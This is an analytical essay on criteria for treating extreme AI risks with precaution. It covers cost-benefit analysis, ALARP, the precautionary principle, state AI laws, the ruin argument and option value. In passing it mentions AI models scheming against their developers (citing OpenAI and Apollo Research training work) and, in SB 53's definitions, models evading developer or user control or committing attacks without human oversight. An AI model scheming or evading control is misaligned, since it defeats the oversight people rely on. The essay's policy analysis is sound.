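# Criteria for Treating Extreme AI Risks with Precaution Rather Than Ordinary Risk Management

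## Ordinary risk management and precaution

Governments and companies face far more possible harms than they can prevent, and they handle nearly all of them, including those from car brakes and chemical plants, through ordinary risk management. They estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, compare that with the cost of preventing it, and reduce the risk as far as the cost seems justified. A competing approach for a small number of dangers is precautionary treatment, which means acting against a risk before anyone has established its probability, for example by requiring proof of safety, requiring safeguards in advance, or halting the activity. Lawyers developed the idea mainly for environmental damage. Some writers and officials now want to apply it to the most extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI), such as weapons of mass killing built with an AI system's help, or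 humans losing control of AI systems.

AI is an awkward case for ordinary risk management. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible but cannot put a likelihood on, and risks whose very existence scientists dispute. They place human extinction through AI in the third group. In a 2022 survey that they cite, over a third of the AI researchers who answered thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has dismissed talk of machines run amok as "speculative fiction". Deciding whether such a risk calls for precaution or ordinary risk management requires selection criteria, which are properties that a risk must have to receive precautionary treatment, or that count in favour of it.

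### Expected value and the price of a safety feature

Ordinary risk management is based on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $50, so a device that removes the risk is worth buying only if it costs less than $50. Cost-benefit analysis applies the same calculation to public policy, converting every cost and benefit into a common unit, usually money.

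A recent US rule on automatic emergency braking, which uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and brakes the car, shows how ordinary risk management works. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, made the system compulsory on new cars and light trucks. According to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, NHTSA expects the rule to prevent 362 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries, at a cost of about $354 million a year in 2020 dollars, or about $23 per vehicle. NHTSA's figures for deaths and injuries are also annual.

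To compare deaths with dollars, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in danger, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to avert one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current official figure and $11.6 million for 2020. At the 2020 value, averting 362 deaths is worth about $4.2 billion, roughly twelve times the cost of the rule, not counting injuries. The rule would break even at about 31 deaths averted a year, so it would still pass if the regulator had overestimated the lives saved tenfold.

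Regulators can also revise their decisions about routine risks. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031 because current systems still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The consequences of the delay will come as separate crashes, so officials can count them and change the rule again.

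### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard that dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. ALARP favours safety more than a standard cost-benefit analysis, which supports a measure only if its benefits outweigh its costs. Under ALARP, employers must adopt a measure unless they can show that the sacrifice involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the standard, gives its staff two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. It says that spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but that spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

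Most cases fall in between, and HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a worked example of one. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts put its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, 20 deaths at £1,336,800 each, multiplied by the yearly probability and by 25, come to £6,684. Adding the injuries brings the total expected benefit of eliminating the risk to £9,283. Under ALARP, this benefit is multiplied by a "disproportion factor", which is unlikely to exceed ten here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

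The sum is small because the probability is small. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the same explosion would justify a hundred times the spending. HSE warns that inputs to such analyses can be uncertain by factors of three or more, and it expects companies to test how much their conclusions depend on them. The disproportion factor has no formula either, but HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors use rules of thumb of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. The larger the risk, the further costs must exceed benefits before an employer can refuse a safety measure. ALARP already contains some of the caution that people associate with the precautionary approach, though it does not guarantee zero risk.

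In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that ordinary safety engineering could help with advanced AI. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce it if they can't, and then decide whether to accept the risk that remains. As an example of reduction, the paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, on training models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. The training cut the risk from over 10% to under 1%, but somebody must still decide whether the remainder is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues note that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP, the principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", eases this difficulty because a developer may stop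 where more effort would be grossly disproportionate. This is doubtful, because disproportion is a ratio of cost to risk, and no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite risk. ALARP works only once someone has set a limit on how large the danger could be, with a figure or at least a judgement.

### The precautionary principle and its three forms

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the most influential answer to what a government should do while experts still disagree about the figure. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

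The Rio Declaration's wording of the precautionary principle is more modest than its reputation. It applies only to threats above a certain level of seriousness, and it rules out only one reason for delay, the lack of full scientific certainty. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) distinguishes cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal, from cost-benefit analysis, which tests whether the goal's benefits exceed its costs. Rio calls for cost-effective measures but does not require proof that they would pass a cost-benefit test.

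The Rio Declaration is also about the environment. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle now extends beyond that field, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and European court rulings on health and consumer safety. They acknowledge that in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body found that the principle still awaited an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. Their argument is a plausible reading of where the law is heading, but it is not settled law.

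"The precautionary principle" refers to several rules that differ considerably in strength. Suppose some researchers report that a forthcoming AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, other researchers dispute this, and a regulator has drafted a rule that would require tests before release.

Under the weak form, used in the Rio Declaration, uncertainty alone does not justify inaction. The regulator may not shelve the draft merely because the researchers disagree, but may shelve it for another reason, such as that a cheaper measure would do the same job. A closely related reading permits governments to restrict a product on incomplete evidence. This matters mostly as a defence in trade disputes. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the same appeal body accepted that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion, provided it comes from qualified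 and respected sources.

A stronger form requires the regulator to act on the pathogen report, though it can choose which measures to take. Druzin and colleagues find support for such a duty in a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea on states that sponsor seabed mining. Under that opinion, those states must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage, even where the science is insufficient, so long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Union's top court ruled similarly in 2016 that the legislature had to act once it became aware of serious scientific information about possible health risks from a relatively new product.

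The strongest form of precaution shifts the burden of proof. A developer must show that its model is safe before releasing it, and the regulator need not show that it is dangerous. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature applies a version of this rule to activities whose possible harms are not fully understood. The best reason for the rule is that the party creating the danger often holds most of the information about it, as Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice argued in a 1995 dissent on French nuclear tests. Druzin and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI developers but concede that burden-shifting lacks sufficient international support. The court also held in 2010 that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

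How hard the burden is to meet depends on what counts as proof. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) requires scientific near-certainty of safety, which few new technologies could demonstrate. With a lower standard, the rule starts to resemble ALARP, where the employer also bears a burden of proof, but about the cost of further safety rather than safety itself.

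### What precaution can mean for AI

People often hear "precaution" and think of a ban. A ban is one measure among many, and most of the others are a good deal milder. From lighter to heavier, they include:

- Reporting and sharing information. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant, on grounds of "prudence and caution". Druzin and colleagues envisage cooperation between states over AI on a similar footing.
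- A way to stop the system. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it, by a stop button or something similar.
- Safeguards during development. Feakins and colleagues mention changes to a model's training that limit its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Assessment and safeguards before release. A California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Some AI companies have adopted capability thresholds of their own, levels of model ability at which they have said in advance that they will add stronger safeguards or stop.
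- Proof of safety as a condition of release. One vehicle for this is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry has worked with safety cases since 1965.
- A ban on certain uses, or a halt in development. The AI Act prohibits some kinds of AI system outright. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on developing more powerful systems, and no pause followed.

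How strong a version of the precautionary principle a government accepts does not determine how strict its measures must be. A government with a duty to act could meet that duty with a reporting rule, while one that accepts only the weak form of the principle could still impose a moratorium. Agreeing that a risk deserves precautionary treatment therefore settles little about what should happen to the technology.

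### Why a selection rule is needed

Under the burden-shifting form of precaution, manufacturers covered by the braking rule would have to show with near-certainty that automatic braking will never cause a death. None could, because a car that brakes by itself will sometimes brake when it should not, and the car behind may hit it. NHTSA is asking for evidence on unexpected braking. The device would therefore be kept off the road, and the 362 lives a year it is expected to save would be lost. The same reasoning would stop most medicines and probably most bridges. Critics say that, pressed far enough, it also forbids precautionary measures, since those carry their own risks.

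If regulators never apply the precautionary principle, they can easily leave out dangers that are hard to quantify. Phillips-Robins observes that US courts have let agencies treat some small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero, and that in 2022 there was no public regulatory analysis that tried to value preventing a bioterrorist attack or regulating hostile AI. He rejects the precautionary principle and proposes better cost-benefit analysis, with written reasons alongside the numbers. Taleb and colleagues have a similar worry but defend the principle for some risks. They would keep cost-benefit analysis for harms that are local and recoverable, and make precaution decisive only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin. Elsewhere, precaution would be one consideration among others, as it was in the case against cigarettes before the evidence became overwhelming.

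The legal texts already supply the main criteria for such a boundary. The Rio Declaration refers to serious or irreversible damage and to a lack of full scientific certainty, and the seabed opinion adds plausible indications of risk. Severity is the size of the harm if it happens, measured in deaths, money or the share of humanity affected. Irreversibility means that nobody can undo the harm, or the act that leads to it, in time or at any feasible cost. Uncertainty counts as a criterion when it is deep, meaning that nobody can give well-founded probabilities for the outcomes. Plausibility is the minimum evidence or causal explanation that a feared harm needs before it counts.

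## Severity: how large a harm has to be

One way to decide whether a harm is severe enough for precaution is to set a threshold in deaths or dollars. The other is to distinguish in kind between losses that a society can recover from and losses that end it. Numerical thresholds are easier to write into law, but those in use range from about 50 deaths to tens of millions.

### Thresholds in deaths and dollars

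The lowest thresholds come from American state law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage.

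As first signed in December 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set a higher threshold than California's law, at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the figure of 50. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In June 2026, the Illinois legislature sent its governor a bill whose definition Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois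 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its own rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher bar. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says that a high bar directs attention to the worst risks and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties, including state law, uses a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. A model that might cause 500 deaths therefore poses a catastrophic risk under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but falls below the bar in the *Preparedness Framework*. In its proposals to governments, Anthropic (2026)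 recommends a definition in line with California's.

Academic definitions set far higher thresholds than any of these. Phillips-Robins reserves "catastrophic" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. He cites another scholar whose definition excludes a disaster that kills ten thousand people but includes one that kills ten million. Covid-19, which had killed an estimated 22 million people when he was writing, meets both definitions.

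| Threshold | People | Money | What follows for a risk above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework; developers report incidents |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | If other criteria are met, safeguards before release, or a halt in development |
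| Phillips-Robins | At least tens of millions dead | None given | Government agencies assess the risk and report on it |

California's and OpenAI's thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information, which a legislature can reasonably require at a fairly low level of harm. OpenAI uses its threshold to help decide which capabilities could keep a product off the market. Phillips-Robins uses his number to identify risks that federal agencies neglect. None of the three figures comes with an argument that ordinary risk management stops working at that level of harm.

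The value of a statistical life offers a rough check on whether each definition's thresholds for deaths and economic damage are consistent. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths, which is close to California's threshold of 50. OpenAI's thresholds are less consistent. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, or about 14,000 deaths, but 2,000 deaths would also meet its definition, so a purely economic disaster has to be about seven times worse than a deadly one to count.

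Fifty deaths is also well within the range that safety regulators handle routinely. The British regulator applies an ordinary cost-benefit calculation to its example of a chemical plant explosion that causes 20 deaths and 340 injuries. If just 31 of those injuries were serious, the total of deaths and serious injuries would exceed California's threshold. A threshold at this level can be used to decide what a company reports, but crossing it doesn't show that cost-benefit analysis has failed.

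### What the legal wording excludes

The phrase "single incident" narrows SB 53's threshold considerably, because it excludes harm that builds up from many separate events. The US rule on automatic braking should prevent 362 deaths a year, seven times California's figure, but those deaths would occur in hundreds of different crashes. It is sensible to treat such harm differently, since separate accidents give a regulator time to notice a pattern and respond. The boundary is not always clear, though. Suppose an AI model, acting without supervision, tricked a million people out of $2,000 each over two years. The losses would total $2 billion, but the statute does not define "incident", so a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or a million.

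The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both this conduct and the scale of harm, although a summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the three alongside the casualty figure as if any one item were enough. If a hacker directed a model at each step of an attack on a hospital network, the incident would probably fall outside the definition even if 60 patients died, because the model was acting under human oversight. A bridge collapse caused by a model's bad engineering advice would probably fall outside it too.

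The phrase "foreseeable and material" in SB 53 makes the test depend on probability as well as the size of the harm. The law defines neither word. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could have anticipated it, and material if it is substantial enough to matter to a decision. A one-in-a-trillion chance that a model kills 51 people is presumably immaterial, but the law doesn't specify where materiality begins. The wording is still broader than the test in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 2% chance of disaster can be foreseeable even though few people would call the disaster probable.

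The foreseeability test also means that if nobody could reasonably have anticipated a way for a model to cause mass death, the law doesn't count that danger as a catastrophic risk until somebody does anticipate it. California's legislature says it wants developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is close to ordinary risk management. The strongest argument for precaution instead is based on the harms that nobody foresees.

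### Ruin as a difference in kind

Taleb and colleagues set the threshold for precaution at ruin, a loss from which the system exposed to it cannot recover. A gambler who loses all his money, rather than half of it, cannot keep playing to win it back. Probability theorists call this an absorbing barrier, a point at which a process stops, whatever gains might have come later. Taleb and colleagues reserve precaution for systemic ruin, which spreads through a whole society or ecosystem, and leave individuals free to risk their own ruin.

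A table in the paper contrasts the two kinds of risk. In condensed form, the contrast is:

| | Ordinary risk management | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the harm | Local | Spreads through the whole system |
| Recovery | Possible | Impossible |
| Causes | Independent of each other | Interconnected |
| Range of outcomes | Thin-tailed | Fat-tailed |
| Origin of the change | Evolved, or built up by small trials | Designed by people from the top down |
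| Basis for action | Evidence from past events | Analysis of how fragile the system is |
| Decision rule | Weigh costs against benefits | Avoid at all costs |

"Tails" are the extreme ends of a probability distribution. Heart attacks have thin tails. No single day could account for 99% of a year's cases, so past averages are a good guide to the future. Pandemics and financial crises have fat tails, because one event can outweigh all the others combined, and a long calm record may only mean that such an event hasn't happened yet. The paper's example is the period of economic stability from the 1980s onward, which reassured analysts who relied on historical data until the crash of 2008. Connections between the parts of a system make tails fatter, because a failure in one part then spreads to others.

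Something is "fragile", in the specific sense used here, if one large shock harms it disproportionately more than many small ones. For example, a fall from ten metres does more than ten times the damage of a fall from one metre. The size of an activity therefore matters as well as its type, and a society may safely tolerate small amounts of something that would be disastrous in large ones.

Taleb and colleagues also sort risks into four groups, according to whether the tails are thin or fat and whether exposure is local or systemic. They apply precaution only to risks with both fat tails and systemic exposure. Within that group, a harm that amounts to ruin is severe enough to justify precaution whether its probability is known or unknown, large or small. This goes further than the Rio Declaration, where precaution is a response to a lack of scientific certainty.

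The table's rows can conflict. A large asteroid strike would be global and irreversible, but nobody designed it. Influenza viruses evolved, and they cause pandemics after passing from birds or pigs to humans. The paper's explanation, that the virus has left the setting in which it evolved, is reasonable, but it means that "evolved" is a poor guide to safety by itself. The rows on reach and recovery matter most, and a person could accept them while rejecting the row on origins entirely.

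Phillips-Robins draws a less sharp line between catastrophe and extinction. He accepts that the death of everyone differs greatly from the death of several billion people, but thinks the two raise largely the same policy questions, often with only the numbers changed. Taleb and colleagues argue, in effect, that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because it also removes the future. Both claims can be true, since the loss of the future is a reason to assign a much larger number to the harm of extinction. Whether it also calls for a different method depends on two further arguments, about repetition and infinity.

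### The chance of ruin after many exposures

Small risks of ruin accumulate. Let *p* be the chance of ruin each time a society takes a particular risk. The chance of surviving once is 1 − *p*. If the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of ruin at some point is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Taleb and colleagues use the example of a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin per exposure. The chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures, 9.5% after 1,000, about 50% after 6,931 and 99.3% after 50,000. A society that took the risk once a year would take nearly 7,000 years to reach a 50% chance of ruin, but one that took it once a day would take only 19. Anyone who accepts the first exposure because 1 in 10,000 is small has the same reason to accept the next. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it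 were inevitable".

That conclusion depends on assumptions that often fail. The formula holds *p* constant, but people usually get better at things. If the first exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk and each later one is 1% less risky than the one before, the total chance of ruin can't exceed 1 in 10,000 divided by 0.01, or 1%, however many exposures there are. In general, ruin is certain in the long run only if the sum of the individual risks grows without limit. Even then, it may take too long to matter in practice. If the risk on the *n*th exposure is 1 in 10,000 divided by *n*, the sum grows without limit, but so slowly that the number of exposures needed to reach a 50% chance of ruin has more than 3,000 digits.

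The formula also assumes independence, which matters more for a new technology. Suppose scientists are 99% sure that a technology cannot cause ruin, but think there is a 1% chance that it carries a 1-in-100 risk each time someone uses it. The chance of ruin on the first use is 1 in 10,000, as before. But however often people use the technology, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 1%, because there is a 99% chance that it carries no such risk at all. A probability that reflects ignorance about how the world works does not compound the way independent risks do. Disagreement over whether AI could cause human extinction at least partly reflects this kind of ignorance, so compounding one expert's estimate across many models could badly overstate the total risk.

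A one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 stays at 1 in 10,000, and a decision-maker has to judge on other grounds whether it is acceptable.

### What follows from an infinite cost

The second argument would rule out even one exposure. Taleb and colleagues measure harm as total destruction over time. Extinction is permanent, so by this measure its harm is infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk, and cost-benefit analysis is no longer useful.

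If extinction counts as infinitely bad, a 1-in-2 chance of it and a 1-in-a-billion chance have the same expected harm, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the second. Doing nothing also carries some risk of extinction. Volcanic eruptions and meteor impacts probably contributed to past mass extinctions, as the paper acknowledges, and a technology that a government stops might have been the one that deflected an asteroid or contained a plague. Since every available option has some chance of ending in extinction, they all have the same infinite expected harm.

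The paper's answer is that some risks are "practically of probability zero". Life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so society may disregard the ordinary hazards of nature. This is a sensible judgement about likelihood. But if a loss is infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is an infinite expected loss, so only a probability of exactly zero can be disregarded. And if nature's small probabilities can be rounded down to zero, a developer can ask for the same treatment. The dispute is then about how small a probability has to be, a question the appeal to infinity was supposed to make unnecessary.

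The way of measuring harm is also too broad. Any permanent loss adds up to infinity if one counts it for ever, including the extinction of a single species of beetle. Taleb and colleagues limit their argument to the complete destruction of a system or of something irreplaceable in it, but the limit comes from their judgement about what matters and not from the arithmetic. Human extinction, for its part, would cut off a future that is enormous and still finite, because the Earth will not remain habitable for ever. (The economist Martin Weitzman's theorem on fat tails, a more careful route to unbounded expected losses, does not rely on adding up harm over endless time.)

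One repair is to drop the infinities and rank options by their chance of ruin, using other harms and benefits only to break ties. This rule does rank a 1 in a billion chance of ruin as better than a 1 in 2 chance. But it would also require a government to give up all of modern medicine if that lowered the chance of extinction from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1.1 billion. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. People who set any limit on how much ordinary welfare they would sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk of ruin are treating ruin as very bad but finite, and are back to weighing it against other harms and benefits.

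### Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

Taleb and colleagues apply their test to genetically modified crops and nuclear power. They would place severe limits on the crops but leave nuclear power mostly to ordinary risk management.

The verdict on nuclear power depends on scale. A meltdown can do great damage, but scientists have studied the dangers closely and the damage stays within a region, so a cost-benefit analysis means something. At large scale the paper would apply precaution to nuclear energy as well, because of "an unseen risk", and it adds a concern about waste that stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. It does not say how many reactors are too many, only that analysts should work out a level at which the threat never ceases to be local. For an energy ministry, that is the number that matters. (Taleb disclosed that an association of the nuclear industry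 had paid him for lecturing in 2011.)

The ecological case against genetically modified crops is that they can cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two, and that farmers plant the same few varieties over vast areas. The medical case is that almost everyone eats them. In 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90% of American corn, which is in many processed foods. The paper argues that traditional breeding works through small local changes, so a harmful variety dies out before it spreads, and that genetic engineering lacks this safeguard.

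Some critics object that Europeans adopted potatoes and tomatoes from the Americas without ecological disaster. Taleb and colleagues reply that a few harmless trials prove little, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had criticised the precautionary principle for resting on a "false belief that nature is benign". They reply that the principle requires only that nature have a long track record, which it does. Supporters of modified crops also point to golden rice, engineered to supply a source of vitamin A to people who lack it. Taleb and colleagues prefer alternatives such as conventional vitamin fortification and call the appeal to famine deceitful, but they dismiss the argument too quickly. If a precautionary rule delays a crop that would have prevented blindness or death, the delay does real harm, which they can set aside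 only because they treat ruin as infinitely bad.

The contrast with traditional breeding is also weaker than it looks. For decades, plant breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, then sold the useful results as conventional varieties. Farmers also plant vast fields with a single conventional variety. The paper's own example is the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, in which a disease destroyed a conventional crop that was almost genetically uniform. The famine killed about a million people and was one of the worst disasters of its century, but it remained regional. The medical argument has a similar problem. It infers systemic risk from the fact that nearly everyone eats the food, but most of the world's children receive vaccines, which the paper exempts on the grounds that they carry no systemic risk.

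Later evidence has been reassuring. In 2016, after reviewing two decades of research, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that foods from genetically modified crops were less safe than other foods. They also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, although weeds resistant to the herbicides used with some of them had become a serious problem for farmers.

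Taleb and colleagues argue that a lack of observed harm carries little weight without a very long history, and on this narrow point they are right. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale for about thirty years. If the crops carried a 1% chance of global ruin each year, the probability of thirty years without ruin would still be about 74%. The record therefore rules out a large yearly risk but is little evidence against a small one. The same is true of every technology younger than a few centuries, including many that Taleb and colleagues do not want to restrict, so they need another reason to single out modified crops. The reason they give is that the crops can spread. This explains how a mistake might travel, but they are much less clear about how it would then destroy the world's food supply or its population. Without that step, the harm would be widespread but would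 not amount to ruin.

### Limiting the total risk

The ruin argument is a better reason to limit the total risk from repeated exposures, where each carries its own separate risk, than to avoid a risk whatever the sacrifice. Suppose developers release 50 advanced AI models a year for 20 years, and each release independently carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending civilisation. A regulator who reviewed each model separately might approve all 1,000, and would then have accepted a 9.5% chance of ruin without ever deciding to. Keeping the total below 1% would require a limit of about 1 in 100,000 per release. This calculation does not rely on infinite quantities, and it still works if the risk per release falls over time, because the regulator can add up the different risks.

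Ordinary risk management depends on people surviving its mistakes and correcting them. Road safety officials can amend a rule that turns out badly, but after extinction no one would be left to do so. Harms at California's threshold of 50 deaths, or even OpenAI's threshold of thousands, would be terrible, but governments could still learn from them. It is less clear whether they could after tens of millions of deaths, and that would depend on whether the institutions that do the learning survived.

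Taleb and colleagues' practical suggestion holds up better than their mathematics. Analysts can often tell whether a failure could spread by examining how a system's parts are connected, even before they can say how likely it is. If it could spread, the best remedy may be barriers that contain it, which would rule out ruin and let people go back to learning from local failures. Taleb and colleagues warn that more active interventions can introduce systemic risks of their own.

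Where no barrier is possible, somebody still has to choose a limit on the total risk, and the ruin argument does not supply one. Even a 1% limit on the chance of human extinction would allow 80 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive today, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

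## Irreversibility and speed: whether a mistake can be corrected

People can correct a mistake only if they survive it and can undo the damage, or the act causing it, before the losses grow too large. The Rio Declaration does not define "irreversible", and people use the word in different ways.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argued that regulators who face an irreversible harm, and do not know how large or likely it is, should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. His essay *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) separates two useful meanings of "irreversible" from a trivial one. In the trivial sense, every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he cannot get the afternoon back, and the same is true if he works instead. A rule against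 irreversible harm in this sense would therefore forbid both.

Even real permanence matters little by itself. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. Most damage can also be reversed, so the practical question is usually how much time and money the repair would take. Replanting a forest, for instance, may take a century and a great deal of money. Sunstein concludes that permanence, understood this way, mostly makes a serious harm more serious.

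Irreversibility has a more distinctive meaning when it refers to lost options. A government that keeps an ancient forest can still log it next year, but logging it removes the choice. The term is also useful for the loss of things that have no substitute. No sum of money would replace elephants if they died out, and an artificial watercourse does not replace a wild river. Sunstein insists that being irreplaceable does not make something infinitely valuable. Parents take some precautions to protect their children and decline others, without thinking that a child has a cash equivalent. This is a better account of irreplaceable loss than treating it as an infinite cost, as Taleb and colleagues do, but a regulator can't use it to calculate how much to spend, and Sunstein concedes that it is hard to turn into a rule.

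Human extinction would be irreversible in all of these senses. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, is irreversible mainly in the sense that the developer loses options. Once strangers have copied the file, the developer cannot recall it, even if people could repair whatever damage follows.

### What an open option is worth

Economists can put a value on lost options. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Arrow and Fisher imagined officials choosing whether to preserve or clear-cut a redwood forest without yet knowing what either choice was worth. They argued that, because the loss of the forest would be permanent, officials should reduce the expected benefits of logging to reflect the options it destroys.

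The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose that publication brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication also causes damage of 150. If the developer waits one period, it will learn whether the model is dangerous and can then decide whether to publish.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
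|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Release now, with recall possible at a loss of 20 | 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 17 |

Waiting has an expected value of 9, compared with 5 for the irreversible release. By waiting, the developer gives up a period of benefits but avoids a 10% chance of disaster. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the developer compares only expected values. A simple cost-benefit test would still approve the release, because it treats the decision as now or never and 5 is more than zero. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used today's expected values and ignored what they would learn later.

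Fisher defines option value as the value of waiting when one will learn something, minus the value of waiting when one won't. A developer that waited and learned nothing would face a release worth 10 − 15 = −5, so it would decline and end up with zero. The option value is therefore 9 − 0 = 9. Option value can never be negative, because anyone who receives information can ignore it.

Financial economists usually measure something slightly different, the gain from being able to postpone a decision instead of having to make it now or never. Here that gain is 9 − 5 = 4, which is the most the developer should give up for the right to wait. Fisher argues that the two measures are equivalent, but his proof works only if the decision-maker would wait whether or not it could learn anything by waiting. The proof doesn't apply here because this developer would release at once if it had nothing to learn.

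The best choice in the table is a release that can be reversed. If the developer could undo the release after one period at a loss of 20, releasing now would be worth 17. Waiting would be equally good only if that loss rose to 100. A developer can come close to a reversible release by running the model on its own servers, where it can withdraw access, and publishing the weights later if nothing goes wrong. On the same figures, such a trial is better than waiting if it brings in more than 2 in the first period, assuming that it would expose the danger. Precaution can therefore mean choosing a reversible form of an activity instead of postponing it.

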